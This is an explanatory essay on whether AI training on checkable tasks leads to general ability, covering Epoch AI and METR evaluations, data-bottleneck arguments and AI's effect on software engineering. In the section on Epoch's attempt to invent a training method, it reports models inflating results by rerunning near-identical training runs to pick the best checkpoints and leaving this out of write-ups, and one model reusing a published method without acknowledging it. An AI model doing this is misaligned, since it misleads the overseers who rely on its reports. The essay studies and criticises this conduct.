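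Self-correction is more valuable on longer tasks. As Metavert notes, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. If it noticed and repaired half its errors, it would finish about 60% of such tasks. On a two-step task, the same self-correction would raise its success rate only from 90% to 95%.

In November, METR extended its tests to longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, a model designs a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below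 the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design could clear the bar without being useful. The results suggest that models are improving at this work but are still worse at it than at coding.

METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows the same pattern. METR considered the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain about this.

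A developer could try to train choices of this kind by setting a much broader goal. For example, a model could run a simulated company and get a reward based on the company's profit after five years. Deciding which product to make would then be a step toward that goal, and the model could get better at it with practice. Much of what people call deciding what to do might be trainable this way if the simulation is realistic enough. But the developer would still have chosen profit as the goal, and the reward would not train the model to evaluate whether the company should exist.

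### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that language models have goals. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he adopted computer scientist John McCarthy's view of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, predicting the next word doesn't count as a goal because the prediction doesn't affect the text that comes next. Without a goal, he argued, a system has no way to judge whether an action was right, so it can't learn from the consequences.

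This is a fair description of pretraining. Patel replied that reinforcement learning does give models goals, such as solving a maths problem. Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the world behaves. His answer is less persuasive for agents that practise in copies of websites and office software, where their actions change what happens next.

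Developers and users supply these goals, but that can't be enough to disqualify a system on Sutton's approach, because the designer of a reinforcement-learning program normally supplies its reward too. A better distinction is that his ideal agent would pursue the same reward throughout its life, while a language model gets a new goal with each request.

A harness could remove much of that difference by giving the frozen expert a standing instruction, such as keeping a client's accounts correct, at the start of every session. The expert would then pursue one goal for years. But it would still pay the same invoice without the second signature every month unless someone wrote the rule down, because a lasting goal doesn't give it a way to learn from its failures.

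## Whether mastering checkable tasks would lead to everything else

Giving the frozen expert a standing goal wouldn't make it able to learn, but more of the training that produced it might. People who expect this describe two routes. On the direct route, practice on enough varied checkable tasks makes a model good at solving problems in general, including problems that no program can check. On the indirect route, practice makes a model so good at AI research that it invents a better way of learning, which provides whatever abilities are still missing.

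### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Patel argued that nobody could consistently expect AGI soon and also be optimistic about training on checkable tasks. His argument has three premises:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves or they won't.
2. If they will, building skills into them beforehand is pointless.
3. If they won't, AGI is not near.

So either the training is pointless or AGI is some way off. Patel thought it was one or two decades away. He thought robotics illustrated the problem most vividly. With very little practice, a person can do useful work with existing robots by remote control, which suggests that the hardware is good enough. But because the systems controlling robots don't learn as people do, developers have to go into a thousand different homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

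The problem with the first premise is that learning on the job comes in degrees, as Patel says later in the same essay. He compares continual learning to in-context learning, which was already impressive in GPT-3 and is still improving. He expected a company to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Until then, models would learn some things at work and need training beforehand for the rest.

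That period may have begun. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports on a test in which models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. Playing one game ten times is very different from doing a job, but these models don't fit neatly into either half of Patel's first premise.

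A good reply to the second premise is that a system learns faster if it already knows something. The usual reply, that it is more efficient to teach a common skill once for everyone, is weaker because it doesn't cover skills specific to one company. Patel's own example of the biologist and the macrophages shows how earlier training helps. Suppose a developer trains a model on slides from 500 laboratories, and the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in a 501st way. A model that can learn on the job then has to learn only what is unusual about these slides, because its training covered most of the rest. A model that can't learn will make the same mistakes on them every day. The built-in skill is therefore more useful to a model that can learn, although Patel calls it pointless in that case.

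Whether to accept the third premise depends on the definition of AGI. Someone who judges AGI by skills can say that the frozen expert already qualifies, so its lack of lasting learning doesn't delay AGI. The dilemma is a problem only for people who agree with Patel that AGI must learn on the job but still expect it soon. They have to explain how training on checkable tasks would produce a system that can learn that way.

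### Whether practice on one task helps with the next

The AI researcher at Patel's dinner was probably right that a model could learn to spot macrophages, and Patel was right that another small task would follow. The direct route from checkable tasks to everything else depends on whether training for one such task reduces the training needed for the next.

Suppose the first task takes 1,000 examples and each later one takes 10% fewer than the one before. The 45th task would need fewer than ten examples, perhaps no more than a person would, and even an endless list of tasks would need only 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000 in total. If learning one task didn't help with the next, 100 tasks would need 100,000 examples, and the 101st would need another 1,000.

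Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks real training is close to the second case. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, says an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed also quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says that each increase in scale used to bring several new abilities at once, but "now we put in the work to unlock each one". Reed argues that if reinforcement learning generalised well, AI companies would have shown this by now. He says that when Patel pressed Dario Amodei on the point in an interview, Amodei kept comparing reinforcement learning with how pretraining generalised in the days of GPT-2.

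This evidence is indirect, because a company may pay for an environment to get a reliable product next month even if the model would eventually have learned the skill from other training. One reader of Reed's essay pointed out that neural networks sometimes start to generalise suddenly after long training, which researchers call grokking. Slow progress so far therefore doesn't rule out a threshold where this would happen, though the reader admitted that nobody knows where it would be.

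Games provide a more direct test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's results on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so models have read plenty of advice about it. Epoch AI therefore also used the sequel, which came out in 2026:

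| Game, at its hardest setting | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players |
|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire* | 17% of runs won | about 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2* | 35% of runs won | about 95% |

The two rows show that Astra's ability didn't depend entirely on what people had written about the original game. They don't show that it plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The two card games also have a lot in common, and both make it clear who has won, so carrying a skill from one to the other is much less than the direct route requires.

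Lenton and colleagues also found some carry-over in their puzzle experiment, where retraining a model's weights helped it with rules it had never seen. All these tests use only tasks that a program can mark.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI also tested models on work that a program can't mark. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project planning. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much context as a new employee, a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

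*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. At 65%, a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. Hong and colleagues warn that the unmet 35% may contain the hardest requirements, so the score doesn't mean that the models are two thirds of the way to automating the job.

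The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgment, such as designing experiments and interpreting results. For example, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while the human designer's version was simple. But Epoch AI dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

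In November, Hong tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

High scores on standard tests therefore don't guarantee acceptable work of this kind. But a model can reach a human standard even when no program grades the result, as one did on the chart-making task that Epoch AI dropped. This is evidence against the view that models improve only at what a program can check.

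Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the practical use of AI, reached a similar verdict less formally. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he acknowledges, most actual jobs.

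### What mathematical discoveries show about other fields

In 2026, language models proved open problems in mathematics. Such proofs are new by definition, and a proof checker can establish that they are correct. They refute the argument, which a sceptic could still make in 2025, that language models had read nearly everything and had never produced a correct new idea. The proofs still count as new ideas even though they combine known techniques, because most human proofs do too.

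It is less clear what the proofs show about fields without a checker. Making a discovery requires coming up with ideas and recognising the good ones, and in mathematics the proof checker does most of the second job. If only one in 1,000 of a model's ideas is good, a perfect checker lets it discard the other 999 and report the one that works.

Without a checker, the model has to judge its own ideas. Suppose only one in 1,000 is good. If the model accepts that one but also wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones, it will accept about 50 bad ideas, and only about 2% of what it accepts will be right. It could raise this to about half by wrongly accepting only 0.1% of the bad ideas. It could also get there by having better ideas to begin with. If one in 20 were good, a model that still accepted 5% of the bad ones would accept about one bad idea for each good one.

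The best argument for the direct route is that practice in mathematics should make a model better at generating ideas. A model can't find a long proof by trying steps at random, because there are far too many combinations. It has to identify promising approaches long before there is anything to check. Some of that skill may carry over to other tasks, such as noticing that an argument depends on an unstated assumption.

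But a model learns which proofs are promising from thousands of attempts that a checker has marked, and it has no comparable training for marketing plans. Epoch AI's results suggest that models are still weak at recognising good work. Hong and colleagues found that models can generate promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Astra mistook its own setup error for an important finding, so it is also a poor judge of what to announce.

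### Building an AI researcher first

The indirect route requires less carry-over between fields. A model would need to become good at AI research, where much of the work is programming and many results are measurable, rather than at biology or law from practice in mathematics. Patel describes the hope as a million copies of an automated "Ilya" (after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI) working out how a machine can learn from experience. On this view, building skills into models is worthwhile even if machines that learn from experience are coming soon, because one of those skills, AI research, will produce them.

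Patel finds this "super implausible" and compares it to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He says people have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and the automated researcher would have to find it without a child's basic ability to learn.

His objection is weaker than it sounds, since an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention provides. Aircraft engineers can't fly, and evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything. But a version of the objection still holds, because research is a kind of learning on the job. A researcher runs an experiment, finds out that an assumption was wrong and does the next experiment differently. A model that is bad at learning this way will also be bad at the research that is supposed to fix that weakness.

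Patel also infers from how AI companies train models that they expect models to keep generalising badly. He argues that they wouldn't have to teach a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides if they expected it to automate AI research soon. But companies can sell such skills in the meantime, so their spending shows only that they don't expect an automated researcher to make the skills worthless before the investment has paid off.

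### An attempt to invent a training method

Epoch AI tested the crucial step of the indirect route by asking models to invent a learning method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no internet access. Each model had to invent a new technique for training a model after pretraining, implement it, analyse the results and keep going until it beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have seen it.

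On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Over similar amounts of time, it achieved only 15%. Most of this small improvement seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

When both models got stuck, they inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best scores, and their own reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during training. Repeating runs raises the best score because scores vary by chance. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

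Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer had to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

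The test is hard because SDPO is a method that worked, and researchers seldom publish the ones that fail. Many competent people given the same GPU time would also have failed to match it, and Owen and Bye don't report how people would have done. One invention in one field is also a small sample, and they say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. But the dishonest write-ups are a serious problem for the indirect route however hard the test is. A company that runs a million automated researchers can't check every result by hand, and each false one may mislead the next project.

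### AI is already speeding up AI research

AI can speed up research before it can do a whole project alone. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't assess much of the evidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

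Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation if the acceleration compounds.

Whether the speedup compounds depends partly on which work AI takes over. Suppose people spend half of a project choosing and interpreting experiments and the other half on engineering. If AI reduced the engineering time to zero, the project would go twice as fast, but it couldn't go any faster until AI also took over some of the choosing or interpreting. Epoch AI's test suggests that the models of mid-2026 were bad at choosing experiments, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next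 year.

The doubled pace that METR found also applies mostly to tasks with clear answers. It is good evidence that we are getting closer to the frozen expert, but much weaker evidence about a system that learns.

### Reed's argument from missing practice

Even a fully automated AI laboratory might not be able to produce a system that is good at everything. Reed argues that it would soon run out of things to practise on. His argument runs as follows:

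1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need in order to practise most tasks.
3. Greater sample efficiency won't solve this, because in most cases the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data won't solve it either.
5. So the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

At an isolated laboratory, models' test scores would therefore rise without a matching rise in ability. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

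To support the third premise, he asks how well models would write code if the internet had never existed. They learned from an enormous public collection of programs. For most other work, he says, the internet has only descriptions and advice, and learning from these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, there is no public archive of step-by-step records of negotiations, and learning ten times more from each example doesn't help when there are no relevant examples.

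He has two arguments against simulation. The first is that automated researchers couldn't reliably grade attempts at a task they didn't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. The second, which is more speculative, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it, so even a perfectly intelligent simulator would have nothing to copy.

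The third premise is too strong as Reed states it. Companies do have records of work being done, including emails, drafts, meeting notes and records of what happened next. Reed tells organisations with such data that they have more power than they realise, which would make no sense if the data didn't exist. His argument needs only the weaker claim that AI companies don't have this data. That claim is plausible, but an AI company could overcome that obstacle by buying the data.

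### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts much of this and reaches a different conclusion. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves the research again. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects one to happen inside data centres first. Its argument about the rest of the economy has three premises:

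1. Automated researchers will find a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people.
2. Learning algorithms carry over to new fields, even though trained networks often don't.
3. A system with such an algorithm needs only about as much experience of a job as a person does, and companies can collect that within months.

If so, missing data would delay the automation of most work but wouldn't prevent it.

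The second premise is Forethought's main answer to Reed. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Developers designed the transformer, the type of network behind language models, for text, but it also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet it can handle string theory. An AI company could also deliberately look for algorithms that carry over to new tasks. It could develop algorithms on mathematics and code, test them on accounting software, a large online game and an awkward government computer system, and keep only those that worked on all three.

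Reed rejects a version of this idea because he doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems, which evolution had. Forethought's proposed tests partly address this objection, because digital tasks can vary widely and the company would also have some real tasks.

The examples support Forethought less well on sample efficiency. AlphaZero needed millions of games for each board game it learned, and transformers need a great deal of data in every field. Both show that an algorithm can learn in many fields, but only human learning, a single case, shows that it can do so from little data.

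### Shortages during the explosion itself

Forethought also considers whether a lack of data could stop the explosion before it produced such an algorithm, and identifies two problems. The first is that developers now improve their training data by drawing on human experts, and once models are better than the experts, AI will have to create better data from scratch. The second is that new techniques will arrive without the millions of tutorials and code samples that teach today's models about existing ones, so an AI that needs many examples will understand its own inventions poorly. Forethought calls this second problem a "paradigm tax".

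Forethought argues that both problems make every step of progress harder by about the same proportion, so each step would still be shorter than the last. The argument depends on that proportion staying the same. In this invented example, each step would take two thirds as long as the one before if there were no shortage:

| Step | No shortage | Every step takes 50% longer | The handicap gets worse at each step |
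|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |

In the last column, the shortage multiplies the time by 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, and progress doesn't accelerate. This could happen if each new technique relied on several earlier ones that the AI also understood poorly. The handicap would more likely shrink, because the researchers would be working on sample efficiency, among other things. Forethought would be surprised if the shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long, but it thinks a lack of computing power could very plausibly block an explosion.

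It is less confident about the stage before the explosion, when AI has to become good enough to do the research. There is plenty of data on coding but little that shows good judgment about what to investigate. Forethought says skills from reinforcement learning still seem to carry over to other tasks only to a limited extent. If this continues, developers may have to build practice data for most parts of a researcher's work. The indirect route therefore needs some of the same carry-over as the direct one, and it also needs the judgment that models lacked in Epoch AI's tests.

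### How quickly a system could learn real jobs

Forethought and Reed agree that a system would need data from real work before it could do most jobs. Forethought thinks companies could collect this data quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Many companies would refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay them very well, or train a model that only the company providing the data may use. Companies would also find it harder to refuse once a competitor had agreed. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

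The 300 years would be less useful than they sound for work with slow results. Four months of recording can't capture a five-year project from start to finish, however many people wear cameras. The recordings also show only how clients responded to what people did, so a system that tries something different has to wait to find out how clients respond. Greater sample efficiency doesn't shorten that wait. Reed's argument is strongest for this kind of work.

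Identifying macrophages is a much easier case, because a biologist can tell a new assistant immediately whether a dot is a macrophage. A system that learned as efficiently as the assistant would probably learn to identify them on the laboratory's slides within days. Most office jobs seem closer to this than to running a five-year project, since new employees usually learn them within months from colleagues who correct their mistakes. If automated researchers found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, a lack of data would probably delay the automation of such jobs only briefly.

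## What each kind of capability would do to software engineering

Software engineers check much of their work automatically, which makes their job useful for comparing the frozen expert with the fast novice. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), calls verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well. But engineers also do work that no program can check, and they rely on some knowledge that nobody could have given a model in advance.

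### Which parts of the job can be checked

This table gives invented weekly hours for an engineer who maintains the billing software of a company with several hundred business clients. Real weeks vary a great deal.

| Part of the job | Hours a week | How a program can check it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to a specification | 10 | Run tests of the new feature | Anything the specification leaves out |
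| Fixing a reproducible fault | 7 | Confirm that the fault no longer occurs | The same fault elsewhere in the code |
| Making the software faster | 3 | Time it on fixed inputs | Slowness on inputs that nobody timed |
| Security | 4 | Try known attacks | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Maintainability | 4 | Check style and the size of each change | Whether next year's changes will be easy |
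| Design | 4 | Very little in advance | Consequences that take years to appear |
| Finding out what users need | 4 | Count how often people use a feature | What they wanted and never got |
| Knowing this codebase and team | 4 | Ask about recorded facts | Unwritten rules and preferences |

The first four rows, which take up 24 of the 40 hours, have fairly good checks. For a reproducible fault, the engineer can write a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to grade an agent's tests, running them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. But a repair can pass its test and still be incomplete. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a user who reports a fault in one part of the code when a similar part has the same fault.

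Speed is also easy to measure. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for coding agents, is to rewrite part of a library for analysing networks. A hidden verifier compares the new version's answers with the original's, then checks that the new version runs at least 5,000 times faster on average.

Models do well when the target is this clear. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a Berkeley benchmark built from the code of 48 published computer science papers, with the part containing each paper's main contribution deleted. An agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that performs better than the researchers' own. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

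Security is only partly checkable because an engineer can test a program against known attacks but not unknown ones. While Cognition was auditing its benchmark, one of its agents found a vulnerability that a project's own checks had missed, in code the project had already accepted.

Maintainability is even harder to test. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to create a single function through which a program prints all its warnings. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass both this version and one that sent every line through the function. But if a later programmer changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there.

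The last row of the table differs from the others. It is easy to check whether an engineer knows the rule about the one client's second signature, but that rule is private and perhaps only a month old, so no AI developer could have trained a model on it before release.

### How much faster the whole job would become

Suppose AI makes the 24 hours of checkable work ten times faster and leaves the other 16 hours unchanged. The engineer then finishes a 40-hour week's work in 2.4 + 16 = 18.4 hours, about 2.2 times faster.

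The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

where *f* is the share of the hours that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it makes them.

| Share of hours that AI speeds up | Whole job if those hours become 10 times faster | Whole job if they take no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
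| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10.0 |

If a model makes 60% of an engineer's hours ten times more productive, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 2.2. An infinitely fast model would raise that only to 2.5, while extending the tenfold gain to another 20% of the hours would raise it to 3.6. An employer therefore gains more from a model that can do a new part of the job than from one that does the same parts even faster.

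The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If the engineer spent six hours a week on this, the week's work would take 24.4 hours and the speed-up would fall to 1.6. The calculation also assumes that handing the coding to AI doesn't change how long other tasks take. An engineer who no longer writes the code may understand it less well and take longer to design the next feature.

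### Why faster work need not mean fewer engineers

The number of engineers a company needs is the amount of software it wants divided by how much each engineer produces. If 100 engineers become 2.2 times as productive and the company wants 50% more software, it needs about 69 of them. If it wants three times as much software, it needs about 138.

Companies usually have projects that were never worth the engineers' time, and some become worthwhile when the work gets cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This claim comes from a developer advertising its own product, but if it is accurate, the model created new work for the engineers as well as reducing their existing work.

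How much demand grows also depends on whether anyone knows what to build. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, says that cheaper coding lets people test more product ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before. A company in that position can run many more experiments without selling much more software. It might instead run the same number of experiments as before with fewer employees.

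Even if the number of engineers stayed the same, their work would change. In the 60% case, the 16 hours of work that AI doesn't speed up would go from 40% of the engineer's time to 87%. Some people who became engineers because they liked writing code might not want that job.

### Three systems in the same job

If the company gave its billing software to the frozen expert, the expert could build well-specified features, fix reproducible bugs, speed up slow reports and close known kinds of security hole from the first day. Companies often give such tasks to junior engineers because a colleague can easily check whether the work succeeded. The company would have less reason to hire juniors, and senior engineers would spend more time on specifications, design and review.

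They would also have to keep supplying local knowledge, either in each request or in notes. The frozen expert would make the senior engineers' memory of the system more valuable, but they acquired that memory by working as juniors. A company that stopped hiring juniors could have nobody in ten years who knew why its software worked as it did.

At first the fast novice would compete with trainees for senior engineers' attention and produce little useful work. By the time it was a good programmer, it would also know the history of the billing code. The company could then copy it, so one apprenticeship might supply a hundred experienced engineers. Their experience would all be with the same system, though, and the company probably wouldn't sell copies that remembered its clients' business.

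A system with both abilities would begin with the checkable work and learn the rest while doing it. In the example, it might speed up everything except finding out what users need, which depends partly on when users are free to talk. The work it could speed up takes 36 of the 40 hours. If all of that work became ten times faster, the whole job would become 5.3 times faster. Most of the additional gain would come from the senior engineers' part of the job, because the frozen expert had already taken over much of the juniors' part.

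The three systems would also need very different amounts of supervision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the frozen expert makes 90 changes a month and someone spends 20 minutes on each, explaining local rules or correcting mistakes that come from not knowing them. That is 30 hours of supervision every month. The fast novice needs 100 hours in its first month, and the amount falls by 10% each month as it learns. The combined system needs 30 hours in its first month, and that amount also falls by 10% each month.

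| System | Hours in month 1 | Hours in month 12 | Hours in month 36 | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen expert | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Fast novice | 100 | 31 | 2.5 | 977 |
| Both abilities | 30 | 9 | 0.8 | 293 |

Over three years, the frozen expert and the fast novice need similar amounts of supervision, but the frozen expert does useful work throughout. An employer with a two-year project would easily choose the frozen expert, but the novice looks much better for software that will be used for 20 years.

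Good notes would reduce the frozen expert's 30 hours, perhaps by a lot. The other two rows are probably too optimistic for the later months. Clients change their minds and colleagues leave, so there is always something new to explain. The company would also want a person to approve any change that could send money to the wrong account, however much the system had learned.

### What coding benchmarks show

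SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of coding models. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model changes the project's code, and tests check whether the change solves the problem. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

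Lu and colleagues at Cognition describe two ways tests like these go wrong. Some accept bad code because they don't cover enough cases. Others reject good code because they require something too specific, such as the exact wording of an error message that the instructions never mentioned. Even perfect tests of this kind would measure only whether the code works, which is a small part of what a project's maintainers look for.

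Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and lesser points such as readability. Programs check the criteria they can, including whether a change touches files it shouldn't, and a language model grades the rest.

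The task descriptions are short, and an agent has to infer what the maintainer wants from the existing code. In the first version, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50. The second version came out in October and requires larger changes:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
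| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The following month, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all scores up to 100%, depending on the lesser points. At least 49.1% of the changes must therefore have cleared every blocker. If those changes scored 80% on average, the share would be about 61%.

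So a maintainer would probably merge at least half of Fable 5.2's changes without further work, on tasks chosen to be hard. Human contributors often have to revise their first submissions too. Still, someone has to read every change to find out whether it is ready to merge, and Cognition says that models still struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and foresee long-term consequences. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a reason to stress how productive AI makes engineers, but less reason to invent these weaknesses.

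FrontierCode grades each change separately, but an engineer has to build on earlier ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code as the requirements change. In most runs, the code became wordier and more tangled as it grew. If this made each change take 2% longer than the last, the 2.2-fold speed-up from AI would be gone after about 40 changes.

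*SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) comes closer to testing whether an agent gets to know a codebase. It arranges each project's problems in the order they arose, so an agent could use what it learned from the early ones. Asawa and colleagues say nobody has evaluated frontier systems on it because its pass-or-fail measure is saturated, meaning scores are already too close to the maximum to show improvement. In their own series of programming tasks in one codebase, the top-ranked system learned almost nothing, though newer models may do better.

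These benchmarks are consistent with a system that is more like the frozen expert than the fast novice. But a system doesn't need to learn a codebase to do well on FrontierCode, since everything it needs should be in the instructions or the existing code. Better scores there therefore wouldn't show that systems had gained the kind of learning they lack.

### What happens to productivity in practice

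In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers and tools. But the tools are now very old, and the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, which gave them much of the local knowledge that a model lacks. People new to the code might have benefited more.

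METR repeated the experiment later that year. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but in both cases the margin of error included no effect. Many developers also left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true speed-up was likely larger. This bias will be worse with the much stronger agents of late 2026, because even fewer engineers will agree to work without them.

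Companies can survey their staff instead, but people can badly misjudge their own speed, as the first trial shows. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence in a risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and the coarseness of the answers.

Output is also hard to interpret. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but that doesn't show how much of the engineers' work it does. Under the invented timetable above, a model could write every line of code and the engineer would still have 16 hours of other work.

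Kwa applies the same limit to the amount of code. As one reader explains, if engineers spent half their time coding and neither kind of work could replace the other, even instantaneous coding would at most double their output. A company whose code output rises much more than this is either writing code it wouldn't have bothered to write before or speeding up the other work too. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and engineers can sometimes replace thought with code, for example by building three versions of a feature instead of discussing which to build.

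METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is based on what the models can do, so it avoids the problem of counting code. Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. But the estimate covers a whole company's progress in one field, so it can't be converted into a speed-up for an ordinary engineer who maintains billing software.

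### What has happened to jobs

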